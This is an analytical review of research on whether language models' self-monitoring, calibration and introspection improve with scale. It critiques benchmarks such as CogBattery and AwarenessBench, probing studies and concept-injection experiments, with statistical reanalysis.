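Using principal component analysis, Hou and colleagues found two components that were stronger than chance would produce. The first accounted for 39 percent of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, or 0.84 within families. After they removed the influence of size from every task, the first component still accounted for 27 percent. The second was only modestly stronger than in shuffled data, and it changed a good deal when they resampled the families. On this component, the n-back task and a test of ignoring distracting symbols loaded in the opposite direction from a wagering task and the recall of word lists.

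If thirteen tests all correlated with one another at about 0.34, their first component would explain 39 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 on their 12 more conventional tests. The more varied battery still has a general dimension that correlates with model size, but it explains much less of the variance.

On seven of the tasks, more than 70 percent of the models were over one human standard deviation from the human average, and larger models were not consistently closer to it. The table shows some of the main measures. The last two columns give the model average minus the human average, first for all 54 models and then for the nine with at least 27 billion parameters that answer without long reasoning.

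| Measure | People | All models | Gap, all models | Gap, nine large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 0.071 | 0.328 | +0.257 | +0.351 |
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 0.051 | 0.371 | +0.320 | +0.043 |
| Go/no-go: responses when the model should hold back | 0.214 | 0.254 | +0.040 | −0.214 |
| False-belief stories: accuracy | 0.983 | 0.772 | −0.210 | −0.078 |
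| Confidence: AUC | 0.714 | 0.573 | −0.141 | −0.026 |

The large models had nearly closed the Stroop gap, while their n-back gap was wider than the average. These estimates are rough because they come from only nine models. The 95 percent interval for the large models' n-back gap runs from 0.095 to 0.644, and the increase in false matches with model size was not statistically reliable across all the models. Large models still make false matches, but the evidence does not show that scaling makes the problem worse.

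Distance from people is also a poor measure of weakness, because it doesn't show whether a model does better or worse than they do. On the go/no-go task, people respond falsely in about a fifth of the trials that call for restraint, while none of the nine large models made a false response. Their better performance puts them further from people than the average model is. Distance alone therefore can't show that a function lags, which a supporter of uneven growth needs to show.

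Grouping tasks by the functions that psychologists name also did little to improve predictions. Hou and colleagues predicted each model family's scores on one task from its general level on the other twelve, and then added to the prediction its scores on tasks from the same group, such as working memory. This reduced the error by 3 percent, which was within the range of chance, and about 15 percent of all possible random groupings did at least as well. The two working-memory tasks that they could compare correlated at 0.32 in people but at only 0.08 in the models. If functions do grow at different rates in language models, they may not be the functions that psychologists have names for. This is a problem for predictions that "metacognition" will lag, because they assume that metacognition is a single function that grows at a single rate.

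### Confidence reports and wagers

Two of the 13 tasks concern metacognition. In one, the models answered two-option French general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. They were right less often than people (66 percent against 72) but more confident (86 percent against 79). In 47 of the 54 models, and on average in every model family, confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than it did in people.

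In the other task, models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the models placed the same bet every time. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, classified 87 percent of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet.

The wagering results are weaker evidence that self-monitoring lags than they first appear. Hou and colleagues reran the task with the two bets labelled A and B, and then with the labels swapped. Thirty of the 51 models in the rerun chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, whichever bet it stood for. The wagers mostly measured a preference for a label rather than whether the models could tell their good answers from their bad ones.

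The confidence task has a similar complication. Hou and colleagues also measured the probabilities that the models gave to the two options. In the 41 models with enough usable data, these probabilities had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for stated confidence on the same questions. People's confidence ratings scored 0.71. The models' probabilities therefore contained good information about their errors that was largely missing from their stated confidence, as one would expect if next-word training shapes the probabilities and not the reports. This supports the claim that the reporting of confidence lags, which is narrower than the claim that monitoring lags.

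Even the AUC for stated confidence rose with size, by 0.123 for each tenfold increase in parameters (95 percent interval 0.060 to 0.187). At that rate, a hundredfold increase would raise a model from 0.5, the level of guessing, to about 0.75. Hou and colleagues did not correct these values for accuracy, so part of the gain may not reflect better monitoring. Still, anyone who cites *CogBattery* for the low average should also cite the slope.

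### Profiles of ability

Each task in *CogBattery* yields one score, but a model may fail a task for several reasons. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate these reasons with 18 scales, each rating one kind of demand a question makes, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover features such as how unusual the question is. A question about what someone in a story falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated all 16,108 questions, and human raters agreed well with it on a sample.

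A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues select questions at each level of the scale whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers and use the area under it as the ability score. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Unlike scores from a factor analysis, these scores don't depend on which other models are in the sample.

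They profiled 15 models from three families: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama 3 series, and four that developers had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Quantitative and logical reasoning depended much more on whether the model wrote out a chain of steps, and so did learning, abstraction and, to the researchers' surprise, the understanding of other minds. (That last result rests on only about 300 questions.)

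Models with similar overall scores can differ in knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, and a 14-billion-parameter imitation of DeepSeek answered 70 percent correctly. Knowledge was highest in the very large models and lower in the small imitation models, which made up the difference through reasoning. This separation comes from training in reasoning and computation per answer, while scaling in the narrow sense explains only the difference in knowledge.

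The profiles give less support to uneven growth within model families. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues plot each ability against size for the Llama and DeepSeek series. Ability generally rose with size, but the largest models were little better than the second-largest on nearly all of the 18 scales. If gains in most functions slow at the same point, a common limit seems more likely than separate ones.

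The profiles include metacognition, but in a form that supports few conclusions. One of its scales measures how far a question requires a model to identify relevant information. Reasoning models still answered a fair share of questions correctly at the highest levels of demand, while most others levelled off at around 4. On another scale, "calibrating knowns and unknowns", the models' curves were steep and similar, with abilities mostly between 3 and 4, so the models differed less than on knowledge of social science.

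A model scores high on that scale by correctly answering questions that, in GPT-4o's judgement, require someone to keep track of what they know. Zhou and colleagues never asked the models how confident they were, so a high score doesn't mean that a model knows its own limits. The rating was also the best predictor of whether a model would answer correctly, ahead of the ratings for every field of knowledge. It may therefore reflect general difficulty, in which case a rise in the score with model size would show little beyond the rise in accuracy.

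The estimation method also tends to flatten ability profiles, so real profiles may be more uneven than the published ones. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, explains this limitation with the example of a model that has an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences. The model fails a question that demands 4 in formal sciences and 3 in natural sciences, because its natural science is too weak. The method counts this as a failure in formal sciences, where the demand is highest, and leaves the question out of the estimate for natural sciences. The failure therefore lowers the model's estimated ability in formal sciences but not in natural sciences, where the weakness lies.

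### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers now improve reasoning separately from knowledge, the general factor should account for less of the difference between newer models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for this change. He gathered scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, so his core analysis covers the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. The first component, which he calls G, accounted for 90 percent of the variance in those models' scores.

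He then divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks: MMLU, two tests of mathematics, and a programming test called HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

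One dimension came to explain a smaller share of the differences, even though the models kept improving and their scores on G rose with release date. Krakauer's explanation is that scaling dominated in the second period and raised scores on every test, whereas later reasoning models pulled ahead mainly on problems that need a long search. He accepts that four models are too few to confirm this statistically.

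The last figure, 64 percent, is even weaker evidence than it seems. With only four models, scores have so few ways to differ that four unrelated tests would still produce a first component of about 60 percent on average, so 64 percent is compatible with almost any underlying structure. The fall could also have happened because several of these benchmarks had become easy for the best models by late 2024. When all models score near the maximum, small chance differences determine their ranking and correlations drop. Krakauer himself notes that a benchmark stops being informative at this point.

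Krakauer's paper also reports correlations of 0.42 to 0.96 among eight benchmarks, and a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MMLU-Pro isn't one of the eight, so both statements can be true. But the near-zero value isn't good evidence that programming and knowledge are independent. Krakauer required only five models for each pair, and with five models an observed correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

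An older disagreement has a similar cause. Across 27 tasks, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and which related to model size in different ways. Soon afterwards, Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor. Zhou and colleagues say in their supplement that the results most likely differed because the two studies used different samples of models. The number of factors depends on which models and tests are studied, so it can change with each new generation of models even if scaling works the same way.

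### Comparisons with people

Much of the argument for uneven growth relies on comparisons with people, which make it easy to see where a model is strong and where it is weak. Such comparisons tend to mix up two meanings of general intelligence, which Krakauer contrasts. In psychology the term refers to correlations between abilities, while in AI it more often refers to their breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require an artificial general intelligence to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base this definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places general ability above broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge.

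A group of models could have a perfect general factor and still fail this definition if all of them were far below adults in the same two or three abilities. Comparing a model's abilities with people's helps us decide what to trust it with, but shows only the level of each ability at one moment.

Several profiles over time are more informative, and the best available series favours general gains. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* applies the scales of Zhou and colleagues to 21 models, arranged by release date. It combines the scales into ten groups and fits a line through the best model to date in each. All ten lines rise steadily and have passed level 5, though the trend in attention may have a different shape. For seven groups, the post could also use an international school test to estimate the level of a good student aged 13 or 14, which models passed in 2023 or 2024.

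These trends are evidence against the idea that some function isn't improving. But they track release date, and newer models differ from older ones in post-training and computation per answer as well as scale. No question in the set requires more than level 5, so the highest scores are partly extrapolated. The tests are text-only, and Anthropic's Claude models are missing. A rise in every group also doesn't show that the groups rise at the same rate.

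### What same-family evidence would decide

Only a comparison across model sizes can show whether a function is improving more slowly than others, but a low score is easily mistaken for slow growth. Li and colleagues report poor metacognition results for the median model, and *CogBattery* reports an average AUC. Neither result shows how performance changes with model size.

The format of a test can also produce a low score, so a failure that disappears when the question is reworded is not a good measure of the function. Models that always placed the same wager were mostly favoring one answer letter. Earlier work that Hou and colleagues cite suggests that some n-back failures come from misunderstanding the instructions. In Hou and colleagues' own version, the earlier letters stay visible, so the task hardly tests memory. The 32 models that passed a basic check on this task still showed the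 excess of false matches, but 19 of them performed only a little better than chance.

A convincing test would apply a relative scaling law to self-monitoring within model families, using at least four or five sizes trained separately on the same text. Researchers would compare the shortfall in monitoring with a baseline, the model's error on the same questions. They would measure monitoring in at least two formats, such as stated confidence and answer probabilities, to see whether a gap came from self-monitoring itself or from the format. They would also test each size before and after the same post-training, to separate the effects of post-training from those of scale.

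If Δ*β* were clearly positive in several families and in both formats, monitoring would be falling behind accuracy as models grew. If it were close to zero, with a narrow interval, the two would be improving together. A positive value for stated confidence alone would suggest a problem with reporting. Researchers could start with the base models now, because Held and colleagues have released all 255 of theirs. The main risk is that models this small can barely report confidence, in which case monitoring would look flat only because it was still at chance.

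## The case that self-monitoring improves as models grow

A language model needs to know that Thomas Jefferson was the third president of the United States both to name him when asked and to reject the claim that it was James Monroe. Researchers who are optimistic about self-monitoring generalise from cases like this. If judging an answer draws on the same knowledge as giving one, a larger model, which knows more, should also be better at telling when it is wrong. Judging may even be easier than answering. In algebra, for example, substituting a solution back into an equation takes less skill than solving it.

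This position requires monitoring to improve with size, but not to improve as fast as mathematics or to reach the human level.

### Two self-assessment tasks from 2022

Much of this position goes back to early work at Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were trained the same way on 850 billion tokens, so they differed mainly in size.

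In the first task, a model writes an answer, then sees the question and its answer again and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, the models mostly gave poorly calibrated values near 50 percent, but calibration became reasonably good with 20 examples. On questions with short answers, showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

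In the second task, the model estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict how often it would be right. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18 percent. The figure rose to 78 percent when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although P(IK) training had used only questions without accompanying text.

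Larger models did better on nearly all of these measures. Their calibration on multiple-choice questions improved, P(True) separated right from wrong answers better on almost every task, and P(IK) carried over better to new kinds of question. But even the 52-billion-parameter model had trouble with kinds of question outside its P(IK) training, as its AUC values show (an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing).

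| Questions | P(IK) training on trivia only | P(IK) training on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred worse than sensitivity. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to almost everything. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.431. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

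Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is about the world, because whether Jefferson was the third president doesn't depend on who gave the answer. The argument from shared knowledge therefore applies to it directly. P(IK) is about the model itself, but a model could do well on it just by recognising hard questions. To check this, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On questions that only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. The models had some knowledge of their own limits, but the differences are small, and much of P(IK) probably reflects how hard a question is for any model.

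The researchers also concluded that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them, because answers with a P(True) above 50 percent were more accurate than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. But the advantage can grow even if checking doesn't improve. Suppose a model always accepts 70 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. If 5 answers in 100 are right, it accepts 3.5 right answers and 28.5 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers is 11 percent, a gain of 6 points. If 50 are right, it accepts 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so accuracy is 70 percent, a gain of 20 points. AUC doesn't have this particular defect, so the rise in AUC for P(IK) is better evidence that monitoring improved.

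### The association with size in later studies

In their survey, Liu and colleagues find a consistent association between model size and metacognitive ability, whether researchers measured sensitivity, efficiency or awareness of internal states. They warn that the association is based on few data points. The studies they cite tested either models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or large commercial models of undisclosed size, and used different tasks for each. Reasoning models can be exceptions, since in some families the smallest model has the best sensitivity.

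The 2022 models and those in *CogBattery* include medium sizes, which helps fill the gap in the middle, and monitoring improved with size in both sets. It therefore seems fairly secure that, among models without long reasoning, larger ones monitor themselves better. It is much less certain how steep this association is and how much of it would remain after correcting for accuracy.

### States that researchers can read from activations

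Confidence scores are indirect evidence, and some researchers have looked inside models instead. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes for six self-related states: awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, the expertise of the audience, and intentionality (whether to answer precisely or explore). For each state they wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different framing. For self-assessed capability, one prompt described the model as an experienced mathematical expert, and the other described it as a small model that often made mistakes. The probe had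 to identify which framing the model had read.

In the Qwen3 family, average accuracy (chance is 0.50) rose from 0.63 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.85 with 14 billion and nearly 1.00 with 30 billion and 235 billion. Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion, averaged only 0.74. This exception may not mean much, because all six of its scores match multiples of one-seventh to two decimal places and so may come from a very small test set.

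Within Qwen3, there is a clear trend for larger models to represent more distinctly the sentence in each prompt that determined its correct label. A program that searched for the word "expert" could have done as well as the probe. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for computational effort was already perfect at the output of the first layer, before the model had done much processing. This isn't a trend in self-assessment, because the results don't show that a model told it is an expert has any view of its own about whether that is true.

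Researchers may also decode a state that the model does not use. The probe is a separate program trained on its own labelled examples, and it can use any trace that differs consistently between two conditions. The trace affects the model's behaviour only if later layers respond to it. To test this, Li, Bai and colleagues changed the activations along the direction that each probe had found. Changes along the direction for computational effort shortened the 30-billion-parameter model's answers by 28 percent, while its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 81 to 88 percent. Changes along the direction for audience expertise had almost no effect, even in models where the probe was nearly perfect.

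They infer that models encode the audience's expertise without using it. But models write differently when asked to explain something to a five-year-old, so they must use the information somehow. It seems more likely that the probe found a different representation of it from the one that later layers use.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly the gap between what a probe can decode from a model's activations and what the model can use in its answers. The researchers gave a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it read one of them, and asked which one. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1 percent of the time, which is chance. Even in an untrained network with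 random weights, a probe was right 37.2 percent of the time.

The same experiment also gives the optimists some support. The finished base model's own answers were right 89.6 percent of the time, so it had learned to report the disturbance without any post-training. But that was in the most favourable setting, and the figure was 37.7 percent when the researchers disturbed a later layer.

The most useful internal signal for self-monitoring would track whether the model's work is correct. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, looked for such a signal in the mathematical reasoning of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, measures such as the spread of the model's word probabilities correlated with the quality of each step, as judged by a separate grading model. The correlation was significant on school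 problems and fell sharply on harder ones. We would expect this drop if monitoring depends on the knowledge needed for the task, but models of such similar size can't show an effect of scale.

### Knowledge that an outside observer lacks

A model that monitors itself should have information about itself that another model can't learn from its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Looking Inward*. They trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same records of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of it.

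Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on about 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behavior from 32.6 to 49.4 percent, while the older GPT-3.5 remained notably worse. Greater capability may have helped the models learn the skill, but they did not have it before training. The skill was also narrow, since models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help them on other tests of self-knowledge.

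In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models without giving them special training. He recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so that it could not work out the answer from its own words.

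Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Injecting the same concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers, which rules out a simple bias towards agreement.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's test, performed best. Among the others, he found no strong correlation between performance and capability. No base model gave more correct detections than false alarms, so scaling alone did not produce the ability in his test. Rubin and colleagues' base model did much better, perhaps because it only had to choose among nine sentences and never had to decide whether anything had happened.

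A low success rate may also mean that a model has an ability it seldom uses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes this view of concept injection and cites work by Rivera and Africa, who used light additional training to raise detection to as much as 95.5 percent with no false alarms. If light training can improve detection that much, the untrained success rate is a poor guide to how much a model's size contributes to the ability.

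### Games that reward self-assessment

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested 17 models from several developers, using methods adapted from those psychologists use with animals. It avoided self-reports because models can imitate introspective language from their training text.

Ackerman's Delegate Game shows a model how well a teammate has done on earlier questions. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can detect its own limits should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in a separate test. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, the correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer was at most 0.3, or 9 percent of the variance. When he replaced correctness with the spread of the model's earlier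 answer probabilities, the best correlation was nearly 0.5.

Stronger and newer models generally did better, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets. But only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. GPT-5 was the most extreme case, so its poor result may reflect poor control rather than poor monitoring.

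In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but it isn't shown that answer. It has to give a different one, so it must work out what it would have said. Newer and larger models again tended to do better, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman could rule out other strategies on both question sets for just three models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. All three come from OpenAI, and one is a small model, so something in their training may matter more than size.

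Rankings also differ between tests. Opus 4.1 was among the best at detecting injected concepts, but Ackerman calls its performance in the Delegate Game underwhelming. "Self-monitoring" may therefore cover several abilities, and a gain in one is weak evidence for a gain in another.

### Calibration in newer models

According to Liu and colleagues, small models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks. Their survey also describes a study by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it gave to different factors in its decisions, while the older GPT-4o was not.

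Other results in the survey are less encouraging. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predict their own success better than chance, but that their predictions don't improve as they gain experience of a task. When Dai asked models including GPT-5.2 to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the ratings fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings, so calibration figures depend partly on the scale researchers use.

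Calibration error on a very hard test can also fall simply because accuracy rises. If a model reports 90 percent confidence in every answer and gets 10 percent right, its calibration error is 0.80. If its successor reports the same confidence and gets 50 percent right, the error halves to 0.40, although neither model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A frontier model's improved calibration on such a test would support the optimistic position only if its AUC had improved too.

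### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

The argument from shared knowledge explains why monitoring works best on tasks that a model can mostly do, and why confidence is least reliable on the hardest questions. It also explains why base models should get better at P(True) as they learn more about the world, even without training in self-assessment.

But if answering and judging depend on the same knowledge, they can also fail together. A model that has wrongly learned that Monroe was the third president will give that answer and then judge it correct. It can detect the mistake only if it is uncertain, for example if it gives Monroe a probability of 40 percent and Jefferson 35 percent. Supporters therefore need to show that larger models are uncertain when they are wrong, as well as wrong less often.

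Models may find it harder to judge their own answers as they grow. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. Larger models know more, but the mistakes they have to catch in their own answers are also more plausible.

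## A test in which two self-directed functions fell as the total rose

*AwarenessBench*, which Li and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2026, tests 18 models on 15 functions. Models with a higher total generally scored higher on most functions, but tended to score lower on meta-monitoring (keeping track of one's own reasoning) and self-image (giving consistent answers about oneself). These apparent declines would be harder to reconcile with the general-ability view than slow improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that current training probably won't take models well beyond people on every function unless developers add objectives aimed at the weak ones.

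### What the benchmark contains

Li and colleagues treat awareness as the capacity to represent and use information about an object, and they divide it into four dimensions according to the object. Metacognition concerns thinking itself, self-awareness concerns the model, social awareness concerns other people and groups, and situational awareness concerns the rest of the model's surroundings. These dimensions come from *AI Awareness* (2025), an earlier review by the same group.

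Seven of the 15 functions are self-directed:

| Function | What the model does | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-monitoring | Solves a problem that includes irrelevant conditions, then lists the conditions it used | Listing all the necessary conditions and no others |
| Meta-evaluation | Answers a hard question and states its confidence | Low expected calibration error |
| Meta-reporting | Rates itself from 1 to 5 on 18 statements from a questionnaire for people | High self-ratings |
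| Knowledge boundary | Answers a hard question, and in a separate conversation says whether it can solve it | "Yes" when its answer was right, "no" when it was wrong |
| Minimal self | Answers questions such as whether it needs three meals a day | Knowing what a program can't be or do |
| Self-recognition | Tells its own writing from a person's | Correct attribution |
| Self-image | States a preference, such as a favourite flower, ten times | Giving the same answer each time |

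The other eight functions include understanding false beliefs, judging what is polite in a given country, planning, and telling whether a text comes from a test or from ordinary use.

All scores run from 0 to 100. The total is the average of the four dimension scores, so each of the three metacognition functions makes up a twelfth of it and each of the other functions a sixteenth. The benchmark has 14,381 samples, but nearly half are repeated runs of the same 453 expert-level questions, which Li and colleagues use to test both meta-evaluation and knowledge boundary.

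Two of the three metacognition scores are poor measures of monitoring. Meta-evaluation measures calibration but not sensitivity. Meta-reporting gives a model a higher score if it rates itself highly. For example, one statement is about recognising and accepting one's limitations, and a model that was bad at this and reported it accurately would score lower.

### How the two functions work

For meta-monitoring, Li and colleagues generated 200 arithmetic puzzles about the contents of backpacks and laboratories. One condition might give the number of paints in a certain backpack, and another might say that a second backpack holds four times as many. Each puzzle has 8 to 12 conditions, at least one of which is irrelevant to the question. The score for a puzzle is

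$$F_1(G,R)=\frac{2\,|G\cap R|}{|G|+|R|}$$

where *G* is the set of necessary conditions, *R* is the set that the model lists, and *G* ∩ *R* is the overlap. Suppose that six of ten conditions are necessary. A model that lists exactly those six scores 1. If it leaves one out, it scores 10/11, or 0.91, and if it lists all ten, it scores 12/16, or 0.75. Li and colleagues average the scores over the puzzles that the model solved, and ignore the rest.

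This procedure compares the model's list with what the puzzle requires, which may differ from what the model did. A model that worked out an unnecessary quantity and honestly reported it would lose marks. Another could get full marks without any access to its earlier reasoning, by rereading the puzzle and working out which conditions matter, and so could a model that had never attempted the puzzle. The task therefore partly measures skill at analysing puzzles. We expect that skill to improve with scale, which would make a decline more surprising.

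For self-image, Li and colleagues adapted 52 questions of the kind that websites use for account security, leaving out any that presuppose a human life. They put each question to the model ten times in separate sessions and computed Simpson's index, the sum of the squared shares of the different answers:

$$s=\sum_m p_m^2$$

A model that names vanilla as its favourite ice cream all ten times scores 1. Seven vanillas and three pistachios score 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and ten different flavours score 0.10. This score doesn't measure monitoring, because a model could be very consistent about ice cream and still fail to identify which of its answers are wrong, or the reverse.

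### The main results

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest total, 66.1, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.2 and GPT-5 Thinking with 63.6. The lowest total was 45.8. Li and colleagues also found that correlations between the functions across the 18 models ranged from −0.70 to 0.91. Meta-monitoring, self-image and meta-reporting correlated negatively with most of the other functions. Ilić and Gignac found no negative correlations among their more conventional tests.

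The paper also cites unequal gains over random guessing as evidence of uneven development, but this comparison is misleading because the guessing scores differ between tasks. The average model beat the guessing score by 369 percent on recognising misuse and by 62 percent on minimal self. Guessing earns 16.7 on the misuse task and 50 on minimal self, where even a perfect score would be a gain of only 100 percent. An appendix divides each gain by the largest gain possible. On that scale, misuse reaches 74 percent and minimal self 62 percent, the two highest figures among the 13 functions that have a guessing score.

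### How much the negative signs are worth

Li and colleagues plot the correlation between each function and the total. For the two negative correlations, they discuss only the sign and report no test of whether either differs reliably from zero. With 18 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.47 in size to be significant at the 5 percent level. A correlation of −0.3, for example, would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.19, which is compatible with a moderate decline, no relationship, or slight growth.

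Small positive correlations can also come out negative by chance. If a function's true correlation with the total were 0.2, about one in five studies of this size would find a negative value. Li and colleagues examined 15 functions, so two negative correlations would not be surprising even if the true values were positive. The effective sample is also smaller than 18, since the models come from only five developers and include Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, with reasoning on and off.

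The same caution applies to the correlation of −0.70. Its magnitude is well above 0.47, but it is the lowest of 105 correlations among 15 functions. If all the true correlations were zero and the pairs were independent, there would still be about a one in eight chance of at least one correlation that far from zero.

One feature of the calculation makes the negative signs more impressive, however. Each function is part of the total, so it has a built-in tendency to correlate positively with it. For a function that is unrelated to all the others, this correlation is

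$$r=\frac{w\,\sigma_f}{\sigma_T}$$

where *w* is the function's weight in the total, *σ_f* is the standard deviation of its scores and *σ_T* is that of the total, which was 6.5. If meta-monitoring scores had a standard deviation of 15 (an assumed figure), the correlation would be 15/(12 × 6.5), or about 0.19. An observed value below zero therefore means that meta-monitoring had a more strongly negative relationship with the other 14 functions than the published correlation shows. Correlating each function with the average of the others would have avoided the problem.

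The appendix gives enough data to correlate each dimension with the others, but not each function. Metacognition correlates at 0.28 with the average of the other three dimensions, compared with 0.56 for self-awareness, 0.58 for situational awareness and 0.78 for social awareness. Li and colleagues don't report these correlations, which are calculated from their table of scores. Metacognition is the least closely related to the rest, as they claim, but it doesn't fall as the others rise. The interval for its correlation is wide, from about −0.21 to 0.66, and the correlation drops to 0.19 without GPT-4, which had by far the lowest metacognition score.

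Some individual scores are hard to believe as measures of metacognition. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 53.3, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.1 scored 45.1.

The totals in the appendix also differ from those in the main text. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 61.1 instead of 66.1, and DeepSeek-R1 is narrowly ahead of it. This is probably because the appendix covers only the 11 functions on which people were also tested. Its self-awareness column seems to contain only knowledge boundary, since nearly all the scores on the smaller set of questions given to people are multiples of 1/75, as they would be if 15 questions were each asked five times. If so, the 0.56 above is for knowledge boundary, a self-directed function that rises with the rest about as much as situational awareness does.

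Another discrepancy has no such explanation. Li and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers they prefer, but differed by 24.2 points in total awareness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.2, so Qwen3-235B would have scored 40.0, which is below the lowest total they report for any model.

### How scoring could produce a decline

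Even if the negative correlations are real, they could come from the way Li and colleagues score the two functions. They ignore the puzzles that a model fails to solve, so weak models may get their meta-monitoring scores mostly from easy puzzles, while strong models also have to list the conditions of hard ones. In this invented example there are 100 easy and 100 hard puzzles:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
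|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles solved | 80 | 100 |
| Average score on those | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Hard puzzles solved | 10 | 90 |
| Average score on those | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Meta-monitoring score | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The strong model is better at listing conditions on both kinds of puzzle, yet its overall score is lower. Li and colleagues generated all 200 puzzles at medium difficulty, partly so that weaker models could solve some of them, and this limits the effect. But the puzzles still differ in their number of conditions, and the paper doesn't compare models on the puzzles they all solved.

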